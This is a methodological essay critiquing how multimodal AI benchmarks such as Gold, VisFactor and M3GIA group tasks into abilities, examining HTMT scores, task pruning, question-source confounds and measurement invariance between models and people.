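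Gold comes first only on the average. It is fifth on loadings and second on the inverse VIF, and no other benchmark does reasonably well on all three scores. Two of the three, however, measure exactly what the pruning rule selects for. Having thrown out tasks with low loadings or high VIFs, Gold was bound to do well on loadings and VIFs, and the table compares it with benchmarks that had no such treatment. (The later version also gives Gold an "overall" of 2.625, which is just the three scores added to their own average.)

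The average also tends to be higher for benchmarks with few tasks per label. A benchmark with three labels, one task under each, and a correlation of 0.70 between any two tasks would get full marks on two scores, because a lone task always has a loading of 1 and a VIF of 1. Its highest HTMT would be 0.70, making its separation score 0.71 and its average 0.90, far above Gold's 0.656. But with only one task per label, it can't show whether any label groups tasks that belong together. SEED-Bench-2 has the opposite problem, with 27 tasks under six labels. A typical VIF of about 12 is more likely when several similar tasks share a label.

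The number of labels also affects the separation score, which depends on the pair with the highest HTMT. Three labels make three pairs, and six make fifteen. If every pair had a true HTMT of 0.80 and the estimates were typically off by 0.05, the highest estimate would average about 0.84 with three labels and 0.89 with six.

MME shows how much regrouping can matter. The worst pair in the audit was coarse and fine perception, which MME originally kept together. The audit's loadings and HTMT values give a rough estimate of 0.76 for the HTMT between MME's original categories, perception and cognition. The resulting separation score is about 0.65, higher than both Gold's and SEED-Bench-2's. The earlier doubts about MME's tasks still apply, but its original split does better than the Piaget-based one on the paper's own measure.

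Gold's scores correlate with human ratings at 0.736, compared with 0.702 for MMMU, 0.369 for MVBench and 0.275 for BLINK. The lead over MMMU is small. If Gold and MMMU scores correlate with each other at 0.9, which seems likely for reasons given below, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in eight, even with 190 independent models. The Arena ratings probably also influenced the loadings, as in the audit of the other benchmarks. If so, the pruning favoured tasks that predict human votes. A correlation with one overall rating is also not evidence for or against the three layers being distinct.

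### Perception from one benchmark, reasoning from another

Gold's layers differ in the source of their questions as well as in the ability they are supposed to test. Colour, counting, text reading, landmarks and artworks are tasks in MME. The academic subjects match those in MMMU, a set of 11,550 college-level questions that Yue, Ni and colleagues (2023) collected from exams, quizzes and textbooks.

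The published scores support this. MMMU's validation set has about 900 questions, 30 in each subject. In the first version's results table, medical knowledge and the five reasoning tasks have scores such as 66.7, 76.7 and 83.3, which correspond to 20, 23 and 25 correct answers out of 30.

MME instead scores each task out of 200. Each image has two questions, and the score is the percentage of questions answered correctly plus the percentage of images with both answers right. MME's text-reading task has 40 questions about 20 images, so a model that makes one mistake scores 97.5 + 95 = 192.5. Half of that is 96.25, which rounds to the 96.3 that several models in Gold have for text reading. The same table has a stray 147.5 beside a 73.8 in the row for Qwen2.5-VL 7B. A score of 147.5 is too high to be a percentage of correct answers but is possible in MME, and half of it is 73.75, which rounds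 to 73.8.

The 11 tasks therefore divide like this:

| Layer | Tasks from MME | Tasks from MMMU |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 3 | 0 |
| Memory | 2 | 1 |
| Reasoning | 0 | 5 |

Every perception question is yes-or-no, while 94% of MMMU's questions are multiple choice, and models differ in how they handle these formats. A model that answers "yes" to everything gets half of MME's questions right but never both questions about an image. Fu and colleagues found exactly this pattern in PandaGPT, which scored 50% and 0% on counting, colour and position. Answering this way lowers a model's score on every MME task but has no direct effect on its MMMU score.

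Multiple choice has its own biases. When Jeong, Kim and Whangbo (2025), in *SCOPE*, gave Claude 3 Haiku questions from a text-only exam benchmark and moved the correct answers to the positions the model chose least often, its accuracy fell from 67% to 53%. Some weaker models can't answer in this format at all. Fu and colleagues had tried multiple-choice questions for MME and found that models of the time might not be able to follow the instructions. When a model gives no valid answer to a multiple-choice question in MMMU, the scoring procedure picks one at random. Newer models follow instructions better, so format probably matters less among them, but the roughly 190 models used for Gold's statistics include many older ones.

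A made-up example shows what this could do to HTMT. Suppose that all 11 tasks measure a single ability equally well, and that sharing a source adds a little agreement. Two tasks from the same benchmark correlate at 0.60, and two tasks from different benchmarks at 0.50. With Gold's mix of sources, the results are:

| Pair of layers | HTMT when only the source matters |
|---|---|
| Perception and memory | 1.00 |
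| Memory and reasoning | 0.94 |
| Perception and reasoning | 0.83 |

Perception and reasoning pass the strict limit although there is only one ability. Perception and memory are the hardest pair to separate, as in the real data, because most memory tasks come from the same benchmark as the perception tasks.

But the source can't fully explain Gold's HTMT of 0.86 between perception and memory, because in this example that HTMT never falls below 1, however large the effect is. Something else must separate the two layers a little. It could be a real difference between looking at an object and knowing its name, or it could be sampling error. It could also be the pictures. Fu and colleagues took the images for both colour and counting from COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, which may make the two perception tasks agree more than they otherwise would.

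The perception and reasoning tasks differ in difficulty as well as in source. The best model's perception score is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean and the worst is 3.7 below it, while for reasoning the best is 2.4 above and the worst 1.7 below. As with MME's perception and cognition scores, this mismatch alone could lower the correlation between the two layers. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark may be too simple for the latest models, many of which are nearly perfect on several tasks, and they plan to add harder questions. Models have improved a good deal since then, so the ceiling effect is probably a bigger problem now.

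### What the layers contain

Even if the layers separated for the right reasons, their names would still need justification. The memory layer is meant to cover tracking long contexts, understanding metaphor and recalling situations, but its three surviving tasks test none of these. They require stored knowledge of the world, so "knowledge" would be a more accurate label.

The reasoning layer has a similar problem, because Yue and colleagues designed MMMU to test perception, knowledge and reasoning together. Specialists examined 150 of GPT-4V's wrong answers and attributed 35% to misperceiving the image, 29% to missing knowledge and 26% to faulty reasoning. GPT-4V's low scores on electronics or economics were therefore due more to misperception or missing knowledge than to faulty reasoning. Today's models may make a different mix of mistakes, but the questions still require perception, knowledge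 and reasoning.

Xiong and colleagues seem unsure where MMMU belongs. They put it under memory when they sort existing benchmarks by ability, but in Gold they put one MMMU subject under memory and five under reasoning. There is a case for each choice, because solving an exam problem involves both recalling a formula and applying it. But if the theory allows either, it doesn't determine how to group the tasks.

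The small number of questions also limits what Gold can diagnose. In the last of the five reasoning subjects, Qwen2.5-VL 7B scored 63.3 and the much larger 72B version scored 50.0. The gap is only four questions out of 30, so it may not reflect a real weakness in the larger model. Averaging the subjects into one reasoning score helps, but loses the detail that made the benchmark attractive.

### Does Piaget's theory support the mapping?

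The best argument for grouping tasks by theory is that it fixes the categories before anyone looks at the scores. A theory also gives a reason for grouping certain tasks together and limits the labels designers can invent, which sorting by judgement does not. Xiong and colleagues also want the layers to run from simple to complex, so that a model's profile can be read as a level of development. They cite CogLM and SCOPE as evidence that current models have reached the concrete operational stage.

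Neither study shows this. CogLM, a text-only benchmark, puts GPT-4 at the level of a 20-year-old, well past the start of the formal operational stage. SCOPE is about the position bias described above and mentions Piagetian testing only in passing, in its review of earlier work.

The benchmark's layers match Piaget's stages only loosely. Text reading is one of the three tasks in the sensorimotor layer, but Piaget's sensorimotor stage ends at about age two, before children can read. Infants in this stage mostly learn to act on objects and to expect them to persist, and none of the three tasks tests this. Memory is also an odd match for the preoperational stage, whose defining achievement is the use of symbols. Children form memories before this stage and keep getting better at it long afterwards. The two are arguably connected, since a symbol keeps an absent thing in mind, and the description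 of the memory layer does mention symbolic representation.

Piaget's theory evidently leaves a lot of room for judgement about what to measure, since other teams have taken quite different abilities from it. Wang and colleagues use ten, none of them called memory, and *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models* (2024) uses twelve, including perspective-taking and conservation.

A deeper problem is that Piaget's theory doesn't imply that scores from different stages will be distinct. Children go through the stages in order, and a child who reasons about hypotheses has already mastered the earlier stages. If children aged one to fifteen took tasks from every stage, the older children would do better on nearly all of them. Scores from different stages would be highly correlated, and HTMT could be close to 1. This would be consistent with Piaget's theory, since a low HTMT between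 layers would be expected if the stages were independent abilities, and he doesn't treat them that way.

The theory does predict that a model shouldn't do well on a later layer while doing badly on an earlier one. Correlations can't test this, because they don't reflect how hard each task is on average. Testing it would mean checking each model's scores and counting the exceptions. At least one model in Gold's results may be an exception. Qwen2.5-VL 3B scored 90.1 on landmarks, a memory task, but only 66.3 on text reading, a perception task.

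Xiong and colleagues find that models score highest on perception and lowest on reasoning, which fits the order of Piaget's stages. InternVL3 78B, for example, averages 91 on perception, 86 on memory and 74 on reasoning. But the perception questions are about things like the colour of an object in a photograph, while the reasoning questions come from college courses. Harder perception questions or easier reasoning questions could reverse the ranking. To test for stages, researchers would need a way to use the theory to set each task's difficulty, as Piaget did in his experiments with children.

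The fairest reading of "Piaget-inspired" in Gold seems to be a more modest one, that the stages are a convenient way to arrange three familiar labels. The mapping then needs no support from developmental psychology but also gets none, so the grouping is justified only if it fits the scores better than other groupings do.

### The missing comparison

Gold differs from the benchmarks in the table in its tasks, number of labels and pruning, as well as its grouping, so we can't tell from its scores what the grouping contributed. To find out, researchers would need to keep the tasks the same and change only how they are grouped.

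This comparison would take little work, because the scores already exist. There are 4,620 ways to divide 11 tasks into groups of three, three and five, and a computer could calculate the highest HTMT for each in seconds. If Gold's grouping separated the tasks better than nearly all the others, its layers would at least reflect something in the data. If several hundred arbitrary groupings separated them just as well, the choice of Piaget would have made little difference. The comparison should also include groupings that someone might seriously propose, such as the tasks' original labels, a "knowledge" group in place of memory, and a plain division into MME and MMMU. If the division into MME and MMMU separated the tasks best, the source of the questions would be the most likely explanation.

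An even fairer comparison would start from all 85 tasks and apply the same pruning rule under each grouping. Gold had an advantage because it included only the 12 tasks that best fit the Piaget layers, while the heuristic benchmarks included all of their tasks.

Gold should have been evaluated on different models from those used to choose its tasks. Picking 12 tasks out of 85 favours those that happened to look good in this sample. With 190 independent models, a task whose true loading is 0.70 has about a 7% chance of passing the 0.75 threshold by luck. If similarities within model families reduce the information to that of 50 independent models, the chance is about 23%. The published loadings are therefore likely to be a little higher than new models would give. To measure the difference, researchers could choose the tasks using some model families and calculate all the statistics on the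 others. Splitting the models at random wouldn't be enough, because a 7B model and a 72B model from the same family could end up in different halves, and they are hardly independent.

None of this would separate ability from source, because Gold has no reasoning tasks in a yes-or-no format and no perception tasks in multiple choice. Campbell and Fiske require at least two abilities, each measured by at least two methods. Existing benchmarks could supply the missing tasks, since MME has yes-or-no questions on arithmetic and commonsense reasoning, and MMBench has multiple-choice questions on both perception and reasoning. If scores on yes-or-no arithmetic agreed better with scores on multiple-choice mathematics than with scores on yes-or-no questions about colour, that would be good evidence for a reasoning ability that doesn't depend on the format.

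## VisFactor: tests that separate abilities in people, given to models

Piaget's theory gave Xiong and colleagues no reason to expect distinct scores, but other psychologists have spent decades looking for tests whose scores vary separately in people. *Human Cognitive Benchmarks Reveal Foundational Visual Gaps in MLLMs* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) presents VisFactor, a benchmark that gives 20 of these tests to multimodal models. VisFactor's labels have a better starting point than Gold's because psychologists chose the tests for how people's scores on them correlate.

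### Marker tests for human abilities

The tests come from a kit that Ekstrom, Harman and colleagues assembled in 1976 at the Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American organisation that develops exams. The leaflet for ETS's *Kit of Factor-Referenced Cognitive Tests (1976 Edition)* lists 72 tests as markers for 23 factors. A marker is a test that has loaded on the same factor in study after study, so researchers can include it in a new study to identify that factor. Every factor in the kit has at least two tests.

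The kit belongs to a longer line of research at ETS. *Manual for Kit of Reference Tests for Cognitive Factors* (French, Ekstrom and Price, 1963) describes an earlier set of tests, meant only for research and not for counselling or other practical uses. In *An Attempt to Confirm Five Recently Identified Cognitive Factors*, Ekstrom (1975) developed marker tests for several newly identified factors. All this work was about people, so it doesn't show that the same tests will separate abilities in AI models.

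Huang and colleagues left out seven tests that require drawing or listening, and 45 that can be given as text alone. The remaining 20 cover ten factors, which they sort into four domains. The table gives average scores for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the second-best model, and for university students.

| Domain | Factors (number of subtests) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial visualization | Spatial relations (2), spatial scanning (2), visualization (3) | 43% | 79% |
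| Perception and closure | Closure flexibility (3), closure speed (3), perceptual speed (1) | 38% | 74% |
| Memory | Visual memory (3), associative memory (1) | 89% | 96% |
| Reasoning | Induction (1), logical reasoning (1) | 77% | 62% |

Psychologists use "closure" to mean picking a shape out of a confusing picture. Closure flexibility means finding a known figure inside a busy pattern, and closure speed means recognising an object or word with parts missing. In the induction subtest, the test-taker decides which group a geometric figure belongs to, and in the logical reasoning subtest, they choose the diagram that shows how several categories overlap.

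VisFactor's factors come from human data, but its four domains don't appear in ETS's list, so they are a heuristic grouping. VisFactor includes only one subtest each for induction, logical reasoning, perceptual speed and associative memory, although the ETS kit has three or four for each. For these four factors, it therefore can't show whether different tests of the same factor agree. It also has no test of memory span, the part of the kit closest to what psychologists mean by working memory.

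### Scoring against guessing

Yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions let a model earn points by guessing. Huang and colleagues reduced this by requiring several correct answers for each point. They split a question with five options into five yes-or-no questions and give credit only if the model answers all five correctly, which would happen about 3% of the time by guessing. In the card rotations subtest, a model must judge eight pictures of the same card correctly. Other subtests ask about each pair of pictures in four ways ("A matches B", "A differs from B", and the same with A and B swapped). These changes cut the average score for guessing from 22.5% to 2.9%.

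Of the 39 models tested, GPT-5.5 scored highest with 55.9%, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro with 54.0%. The 31 students averaged 78.8% on a sample of 1,540 questions, with three students answering each one. These are the latest published results, from an October 2026 revision of the paper. Models released since GPT-5.5 came out that April may well do better. OpenAI's models had improved from 30.2% to 55.9% in the five months up to its release.

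Huang and colleagues describe the students as ahead on nearly every subtest except logical reasoning. But Gemini 3.1 Pro also outscored the students at finding hidden patterns (81% against 57%) and at predicting where holes appear in a folded and punched sheet of paper (80% against 63%).

As with Gold, the models' uneven profiles may reflect how hard the questions are rather than separate abilities. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, looks much better at memory than at perception, but the memory questions may just be easier. Huang and colleagues wrote programs that generate new questions for 12 of the subtests at a chosen difficulty. On hidden figures, a perception subtest, GPT-5.5's score fell from 94% on the easy version to 25% on the normal one and 6% on the hard one.

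The strict scoring can also hide real differences between models. On card rotations, 30 of the 39 models scored exactly zero, although their accuracy on single judgements ranged from 42% to 61%. Many of these models were probably just guessing.

### Do the factors hold together in models?

Cronbach's alpha for the whole battery was 0.94. This shows that the 20 subtests have a lot in common, but it can't show that they measure separate factors. Subtests from different factors correlate at 0.487 on average. If all 190 pairs correlated at that level, so that factors made no difference, alpha would be 0.95.

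The correlations within factors are more relevant, and they average 0.698. Huang and colleagues report that, for every factor with more than one subtest, the subtests correlate more strongly with each other than with subtests of other factors. Dividing 0.487 by 0.698 gives a rough HTMT of 0.70, well below the strict limit of 0.85.

Individual pairs of subtests follow the factors less closely. Visualization is the most coherent factor, but its weakest correlation, between form board and surface development, is 0.74 and ranks only 40th of the 190 pairs. Only 14 pairs share a factor, including this one, so at least 26 of the 39 stronger correlations are between subtests of different factors.

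A bigger problem is that the statistics include the students. Huang and colleagues computed alpha from 40 "subjects", the 39 models and one row of student averages. The students scored 78.8%, whereas the average model scored about 25%. One subject that far ahead on almost everything raises nearly all the correlations, especially between subtests on which every model does badly. The published scores allow a comparison with and without the students:

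| Pair of subtests | Factor | 39 models | With students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete drawings and concealed words | Closure speed | 0.02 | 0.65 |
| Concealed words and snowy pictures | Closure speed | 0.05 | 0.82 |
| Incomplete drawings and snowy pictures | Closure speed | 0.45 | 0.78 |
| Choosing a path and map planning | Spatial scanning | −0.19 | 0.50 |

Without the students, the spatial scanning subtests don't correlate with each other, and the closure speed subtests barely do. The claim that subtests correlate better within each factor than across factors therefore holds for spatial scanning only if the students are included. No model scored above 25% on any closure speed subtest, so many of the differences between models are only a question or two and could be luck. The evidence for visualization is much better, by contrast, because two of its subtests, form board and surface development,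 correlate at about 0.7 with or without the students.

Huang and colleagues also tried to remove general ability by subtracting each model's average score from its score on every subtest. The average correlation fell to −0.06 between subtests of different factors and to 0.232 between subtests of the same factor. The negative figure is mostly a result of the subtraction, which makes each model's 20 scores add up to zero. Under that constraint, subtests with equal variance correlate at −1/19, or about −0.05, on average.

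The correlation of 0.232 is better evidence of separate factors, but hard subtests can also produce a positive correlation. When all models score near zero on a subtest, subtracting each model's average leaves roughly the negative of that average, so the adjusted scores on all such subtests appear correlated. If the subtraction used raw scores, as the description suggests, it would raise the correlation between incomplete drawings and concealed words from 0.02 to 0.74 among the 39 models. Estimating general ability from other benchmarks, as Navasardyan and Davtyan did, would avoid this problem.

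The scoring also adds some method variance. Two visual memory subtests and one spatial subtest ask each question in the four linked ways described above, half negated. Qwen2.5-VL 72B gave the same answer to a statement and its negation every time, so it scored zero on all three subtests. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so on 85–90% of pairs and scored 3%, 0% and 2%. These scores reflect how the two models handle negated statements in this format, and may make memory and spatial ability look more closely related than they are.

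### The four domains

Huang and colleagues don't report a confirmatory factor analysis or any other test of whether the four domains fit the scores. The correlations they do report give the domains mixed support.

In the memory domain, the associative memory subtest has a close to zero correlation with every other subtest, including visual memory. This is a ceiling effect, since 35 of the 39 models scored above 90% on it. Differences between models in the domain's average therefore come mostly from visual memory.

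Scores on the perception subtest for picking out identical pictures follow a different pattern from the other subtests and correlate at −0.25 with logical reasoning. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the subtest's simplicity. But several strong models scored close to the guessing rate on it, including GPT-5.2 (8%) and Seed 2.0 Pro (3%), while the much older GPT-4o scored about 70%. The newer models can probably see whether two pictures match, so it would be worth checking how they answered before treating these scores as evidence of a separate ability.

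The two reasoning subtests correlate at 0.81 across the 39 models, even though they belong to different factors. But one of them, induction, also correlates at 0.76 with finding hidden patterns, a perception subtest. With so few models, the difference between 0.81 and 0.76 is far too small to establish a boundary between reasoning and perception.

A proper test would fit the four domains, the ten factors and a single general factor separately to the models' scores alone, then compare how well each predicts new results. Thirty-nine models from about a dozen families are too few to do this reliably for 20 subtests. The student data don't solve this problem, because Huang and colleagues use them only as averages. No one has yet shown that the digital versions of the subtests separate the factors even in people.

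### Low correlations with similar benchmarks

Huang and colleagues also correlated VisFactor with 13 other benchmarks. These are six of the results:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with VisFactor |
|---|---|---|
| VisualPuzzles | Visual puzzles that need little specialist knowledge | 0.93 |
| MMMU-Pro | A stricter version of the college-level benchmark MMMU | 0.81 |
| VisualSphinx | Computer-generated visual logic puzzles | 0.23 |
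| GamiBench | Origami folding | 0.22 |
| OCRBench-v2 | Reading text in images | 0.02 |
| MathVista | Mathematics with images | −0.49 |

The VisFactor paper interprets the benchmark's high correlation with VisualPuzzles as convergent validity, because the tasks are similar. VisualSphinx and GamiBench are also similar to VisFactor, but the paper interprets the low correlations with them as evidence of a "unique, non-redundant contribution". By this reasoning, neither a high nor a low correlation with a similar test could count against VisFactor.

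By Campbell and Fiske's standard, scores on similar tests should correlate. VisFactor includes paper folding and surface development, in which a model works out how a flat sheet folds into a solid object. GamiBench is about origami, so few benchmarks are closer to these two subtests. A true correlation of 0.22 between VisFactor and GamiBench would therefore mostly suggest failed convergence. In that case, either one of the benchmarks doesn't measure spatial folding well, or VisFactor's overall score mostly reflects the 18 subtests that don't involve folding.

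The sample sizes make even this conclusion doubtful. Each correlation uses only those of the 39 models that already had a published score on the other benchmark. Huang and colleagues print the number of models beside each benchmark in their charts and warn that some are small. If ten models lie behind a correlation, the 95% intervals are:

- from 0.72 to 0.98 for a correlation of 0.93
- from −0.48 to 0.75 for a correlation of 0.22
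- from −0.86 to 0.20 for a correlation of −0.49

So with samples of about that size, the agreement with VisualPuzzles would be solid, but the low correlations would be consistent with almost any explanation. The benchmarks also cover different subsets of models, and the choice of models can reverse a correlation's sign, as Sha and Zhao found for text benchmarks. This may well explain the correlation of −0.49 with MathVista, which Huang and colleagues count as excellent discriminant validity. Even distinct abilities normally correlate positively across models, so a clearly negative correlation is a reason to check which models are in the sample.

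The finer correlations need even more caution. Perceptual speed, measured by a single subtest on identical pictures, correlates at 0.81 with GamiBench and 0.93 with OCRBench-v2. The induction subtest, which involves sorting geometric figures, correlates at 0.96 with a benchmark of medical questions. Huang and colleagues treat such contrasts as proof that the subtests isolate different abilities. But ten factors and 13 benchmarks give 130 correlations, and the 20 subtests give another 260. With five models, two unrelated scores correlate at 0.81 or above, or at -0.81 or below, about one time in ten.

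Running GamiBench on all 39 models would be a much better test. If VisFactor's labels are right, the two folding subtests should predict GamiBench scores better than the subtest on recognising incomplete drawings does.

### A memory test that depends on recognition

In the associative memory subtest, the test-taker sees 21 pictures, each paired with a number, and must give the number that belongs to one of them. People taking the original test learn the pairs first and recall them later. A model has the pairs in its context while it answers, so the task doesn't require memory. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the memory subtests measure a model's ability "to attend to correct content", and say they kept the word "memory" only to match the original kit.

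To answer, a model must match the picture in the question to one of the pictures in the chart and read the number beside it. Huang and colleagues suspected that models match the pictures by concept, such as "chair" or "fish", rather than by visual pattern. To test this, they made new versions with 10 to 80 picture-number pairs, using either nameable pictures or abstract figures made of lines on a small grid. Each cell below gives the accuracy with nameable pictures, then with line figures.

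| Model | 10 pairs | 20 pairs | 40 pairs | 80 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90%, 79% | 83%, 57% | 88%, 52% | 93%, 33% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 98%, 74% | 74%, 45% | 86%, 38% | 86%, 10% |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 98%, 83% | 88%, 48% | 90%, 2% | 74%, 7% |

GPT-4.1 did as well with 80 nameable pictures as with ten, so the number of pairs it could keep track of was not limiting its score. With line figures, its score fell from 79% to 33%, although the task was otherwise the same. The score depends on whether the model can tell the pictures apart, so this "memory" test becomes a perception test when the pictures are abstract. With nameable pictures, the test is so easy that it hardly distinguishes the models.

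Unlike a correlation across models, this comparison holds the model fixed. It shows that the label describes the task badly, but not that memory and perception are separate in the model, because no version of the task requires the model to remember anything.

It is less clear from the experiment why line figures are harder. They may be harder because they have no names or because they look alike, and a chart with more of them contains more near-matches. Huang and colleagues tried to rule out unfamiliarity as the cause by using strange but nameable images, such as a horse on the moon. Accuracy stayed high, but those images are easy to tell apart as well as easy to name.

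Similarity between the pictures also seems to matter. With 20 abstract shapes from one of the visual memory subtests, GPT-4.1 scored 81%, close to its 83% with nameable pictures and far above its 57% with line figures. Claude and Qwen-VL-Max did much worse with these shapes (43% and 55%) than with nameable pictures. So names seem to matter a lot for some models, while GPT-4.1's score may depend mainly on how distinctive the pictures are. Testing the models with nameable but nearly identical pictures, such as 80 chairs, would help separate the two explanations.

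### Step-by-step reasoning helps some subtests more than others

Asking a model to write out its reasoning before answering also changes one thing while keeping the model fixed. If all the subtests drew on the same ability, written reasoning should raise scores on all of them to a similar degree. Huang and colleagues tested this with three older models, and compared GPT-5.1 with its built-in reasoning off and at its highest setting. They conclude that written reasoning lowers scores on some perceptual and spatial subtests, such as identical pictures, concealed words, map planning and form board, and "consistently" raises scores on the two reasoning subtests.

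The VisFactor paper suggests that people solve some visual tasks at a glance, while reasoning in words forces a model to work through them step by step and make mistakes along the way. In the copying test, students reported judging the overall position of a line's end point directly, whereas the models traced every segment.

The average changes by domain, in percentage points, are less consistent:

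| Domain | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception and closure | +1 | −4 | −1 | +4 |
| Memory | −12 | +6 | +7 | −1 |
| Spatial visualization | +1 | +2 | 0 | +9 |
| Reasoning | +24 | −5 | +4 | +59 |

The clearest evidence that these abilities are separate comes from GPT-5.1. With more reasoning effort, its reasoning average rose from 11% to 70%, while its perception average rose only slightly and its memory average barely changed. The two reasoning subtests account for more than half of its total improvement across all 20 subtests. More reasoning effort would not produce this pattern if it simply raised a single ability.

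The evidence from the three older models is much weaker. Their induction scores all rose, but only by one or two questions out of 28. Changing the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are, moved the same scores by up to two questions. The logical reasoning score rose from 23% to 63% in GPT-4.1, far more than temperature could explain, but it fell in GPT-4o and stayed the same in GPT-4o mini. The most convincing loss on a perceptual subtest is GPT-4o's fall from about 70% to 48% on identical pictures. The falls on concealed words were only one word out of 50 in each model.

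Huang and colleagues also found that longer reasoning correlated with lower accuracy in the older models, with coefficients between −0.18 and −0.35. Models may write more on harder questions, so the extra reasoning didn't necessarily lower accuracy.

The effect of step-by-step prompting also varies between models on other spatial tests. According to the page for Epoch AI's *spatialviz bench*, a benchmark of rotation and folding puzzles, it helps most closed models but makes many open ones worse. A drop on a spatial subtest may therefore reflect a model's training as much as the ability the subtest requires.

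"Reasoning" may also be the wrong name for what improved in GPT-5.1. Most of the gain came from the logical reasoning subtest, where its score rose from 1 to 29 correct answers out of 30. Huang and colleagues note that this subtest depends mainly on knowing how categories described in words relate, and needs very little visual reasoning. The split might therefore be between problems a model can put into words and problems it has to solve by looking.

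Some of GPT-5.1's other results fit this second reading. Its score rose from 0% to 25% on paper folding and from 3% to 25% on copying, and a model can describe at least some of the steps of both tasks in words. Its score on recognising concealed words, which has few steps to describe, fell from 16% to 6%. But induction is a visual task, and the model improved on it from 5 to 12 correct answers out of 28, so a difference between words and pictures can't fully explain the results. A fairer test of whether reasoning is separate from perception would compare purely visual problems that take one step with ones that take several, using pictures that are equally hard to see.

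## Benchmarks built on theories of human intelligence and child development

VisFactor uses individual tests from psychology, while other benchmarks use a whole theory of how abilities relate to one another. Such a theory predicts which scores should correlate.

### The Cattell-Horn-Carroll model

The Cattell-Horn-Carroll model is a theory of human abilities based on factor analysis of test scores. The psychologist John Carroll reanalysed more than 460 datasets and proposed three levels of ability in 1993. Later researchers merged his scheme with an earlier one by Raymond Cattell and John Horn. The levels are:

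- *Narrow abilities*, such as induction (finding the rule behind examples) or vocabulary. Each covers a set of very similar tests.
- *Broad abilities*, which explain why some narrow abilities correlate. Induction and deduction, for example, both belong to fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.
- *A general factor*, which explains why people who are good at one broad ability tend to be good at the others. Horn himself rejected this level.

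*M3GIA* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) counts 16 broad abilities and over 80 narrow ones. Nine of the broad abilities have good empirical support.

The theory divides memory more finely than multimodal benchmarks do. It separates working memory from long-term retrieval and treats comprehension-knowledge (a person's store of facts and words) as a third broad ability. Naming a landmark would fall mainly under comprehension-knowledge.

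Perception fits the theory less well. The closest broad ability is visual processing, which means thinking with shapes and images, such as imagining a block from another side. The theory hardly covers basic skills like naming the colour of a car, because most people do them equally well and factor analysis can only find abilities on which people differ. Models, however, may differ a lot on these skills.

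### M3GIA: scoring models with human data

M3GIA was an early attempt to apply this theory to multimodal models. It covers five broad abilities: fluid reasoning, comprehension-knowledge, visual processing, quantitative knowledge, and reading and writing. Song and colleagues put together 1,800 multiple-choice questions of 18 types, with 300 in each of six languages, and gave them to 24 models and 480 people. The researchers left out memory and processing speed because these depend heavily on technology outside the model, such as external databases.

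The models' profiles differed considerably from the human average. GPT-4o scored 79.6% on reading and writing, slightly above the human average of 78.1%, but only 46.3% on visual processing, where people averaged 81.1%. Models that did well on one ability also tended to do well on the others. This is partly because many questions count towards more than one ability. For example, 35 of the 60 questions per language that count towards quantitative knowledge also count towards fluid reasoning.

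Song and colleagues also gave models a single score for general intelligence, in four steps:

1. For each language, they calculated the accuracy of 80 people on each of the 18 question types.
2. They fitted a confirmatory factor model to 60 of these people. Each question type loaded on one of the five abilities, and the abilities loaded on a general factor.
3. They checked on the other 20 people that the general factor score tracked overall accuracy.
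4. They put each AI model's 18 accuracies into the factor model fitted to people, which turned them into one score.

In English, people averaged 16.01 on this scale and GPT-4o scored 13.85. The models' general scores correlated with their overall accuracy at above 0.93. Song and colleagues took this as some evidence that models have a "cognitive structure" similar to humans'.

The correlation is much weaker evidence than it looks, because both scores are weighted sums of the same 18 accuracies. If the question types correlated at 0.7 on average, a score based on any five of them would correlate at 0.97 with the average of all 18. Almost any set of positive weights would therefore produce a high correlation, even if it had nothing to do with human intelligence. The human weights are also uncertain, since a factor model of this kind estimates about 40 quantities from 60 people.

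M3GIA's procedure assumes that the questions relate to the five abilities in the same way in models as in people. Psychologists call this condition measurement invariance and have a standard way to test for it.

### Measurement invariance, step by step

In a simple factor model, a test-taker's score on a task is

score = intercept + loading × ability + noise

The intercept is the expected score of someone whose ability is zero, which by convention is the average for people. The loading is how much the score rises when ability rises by one unit. Researchers test three conditions, each stricter than the one before:

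1. *Same factors.* The same tasks group together in both populations. If they don't, "fluid reasoning" isn't the name of one thing that people and models share.
2. *Same loadings.* A given rise in ability raises the score on each task by the same amount in both populations.
3. *Same intercepts.* A person and a model with equal ability have the same expected score on each task.

A made-up task shows what can go wrong when the second or third condition fails:

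| | Formula | Score at ability 0 | Score at ability 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60 + 10 × ability | 60 | 70 |
| Models with a different intercept | 40 + 10 × ability | 40 | 50 |
| Models with a different loading | 60 + 2 × ability | 60 | 62 |

The intercept might be lower for models because the pictures are too small for their vision encoders. A model with an ability of 1 would then score 50, and a researcher using the human formula would conclude that its ability is −1. With the lower loading, the human formula would make large differences between models look very small.

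To test the conditions, researchers fit the factor model to both populations at once. They first let the loadings and intercepts differ, then require equal loadings, and then equal intercepts as well. If adding either requirement makes the fit clearly worse, that condition fails. Song and colleagues fitted their factor model only to people, and 24 AI models would have been too few to fit it to both populations.

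Not every claim needs all three conditions. Researchers don't need human data to test whether perception and reasoning scores separate across models. Naming the resulting factors after human abilities requires at least the first condition, and meeting the second makes the case much stronger. Claiming that models have less visual processing ability than people because they score 35 points lower requires the third as well.

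### Do questions have the same difficulty for models and people?

M3GIA's own results suggest that the intercepts differ. These are the average scores on two kinds of fluid reasoning:

| | Induction | Deduction |
|---|---|---|
| People | 86.8% | 60.0% |
| GPT-4o | 58.0% | 59.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 54.3% | 56.4% |

People found the induction questions much easier than the deduction questions, but the two AI models each did about equally well on both. Compared with people, GPT-4o's reasoning therefore looks roughly average on deduction but far below average on induction. This could be because induction and deduction are separate narrow abilities and GPT-4o is weak at induction, but M3GIA's factor model can't represent such a profile because it has a single factor for fluid reasoning.

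Poor vision probably explains some of the gap. The induction questions include Raven's matrices, in which the test-taker works out the missing picture in a grid. GPT-4o did very badly on these, and in one example it described a black square as being at the bottom of a figure when it was at the top. People would rarely make this mistake, so a low score on a reasoning test may mean something different for a model than for a person.

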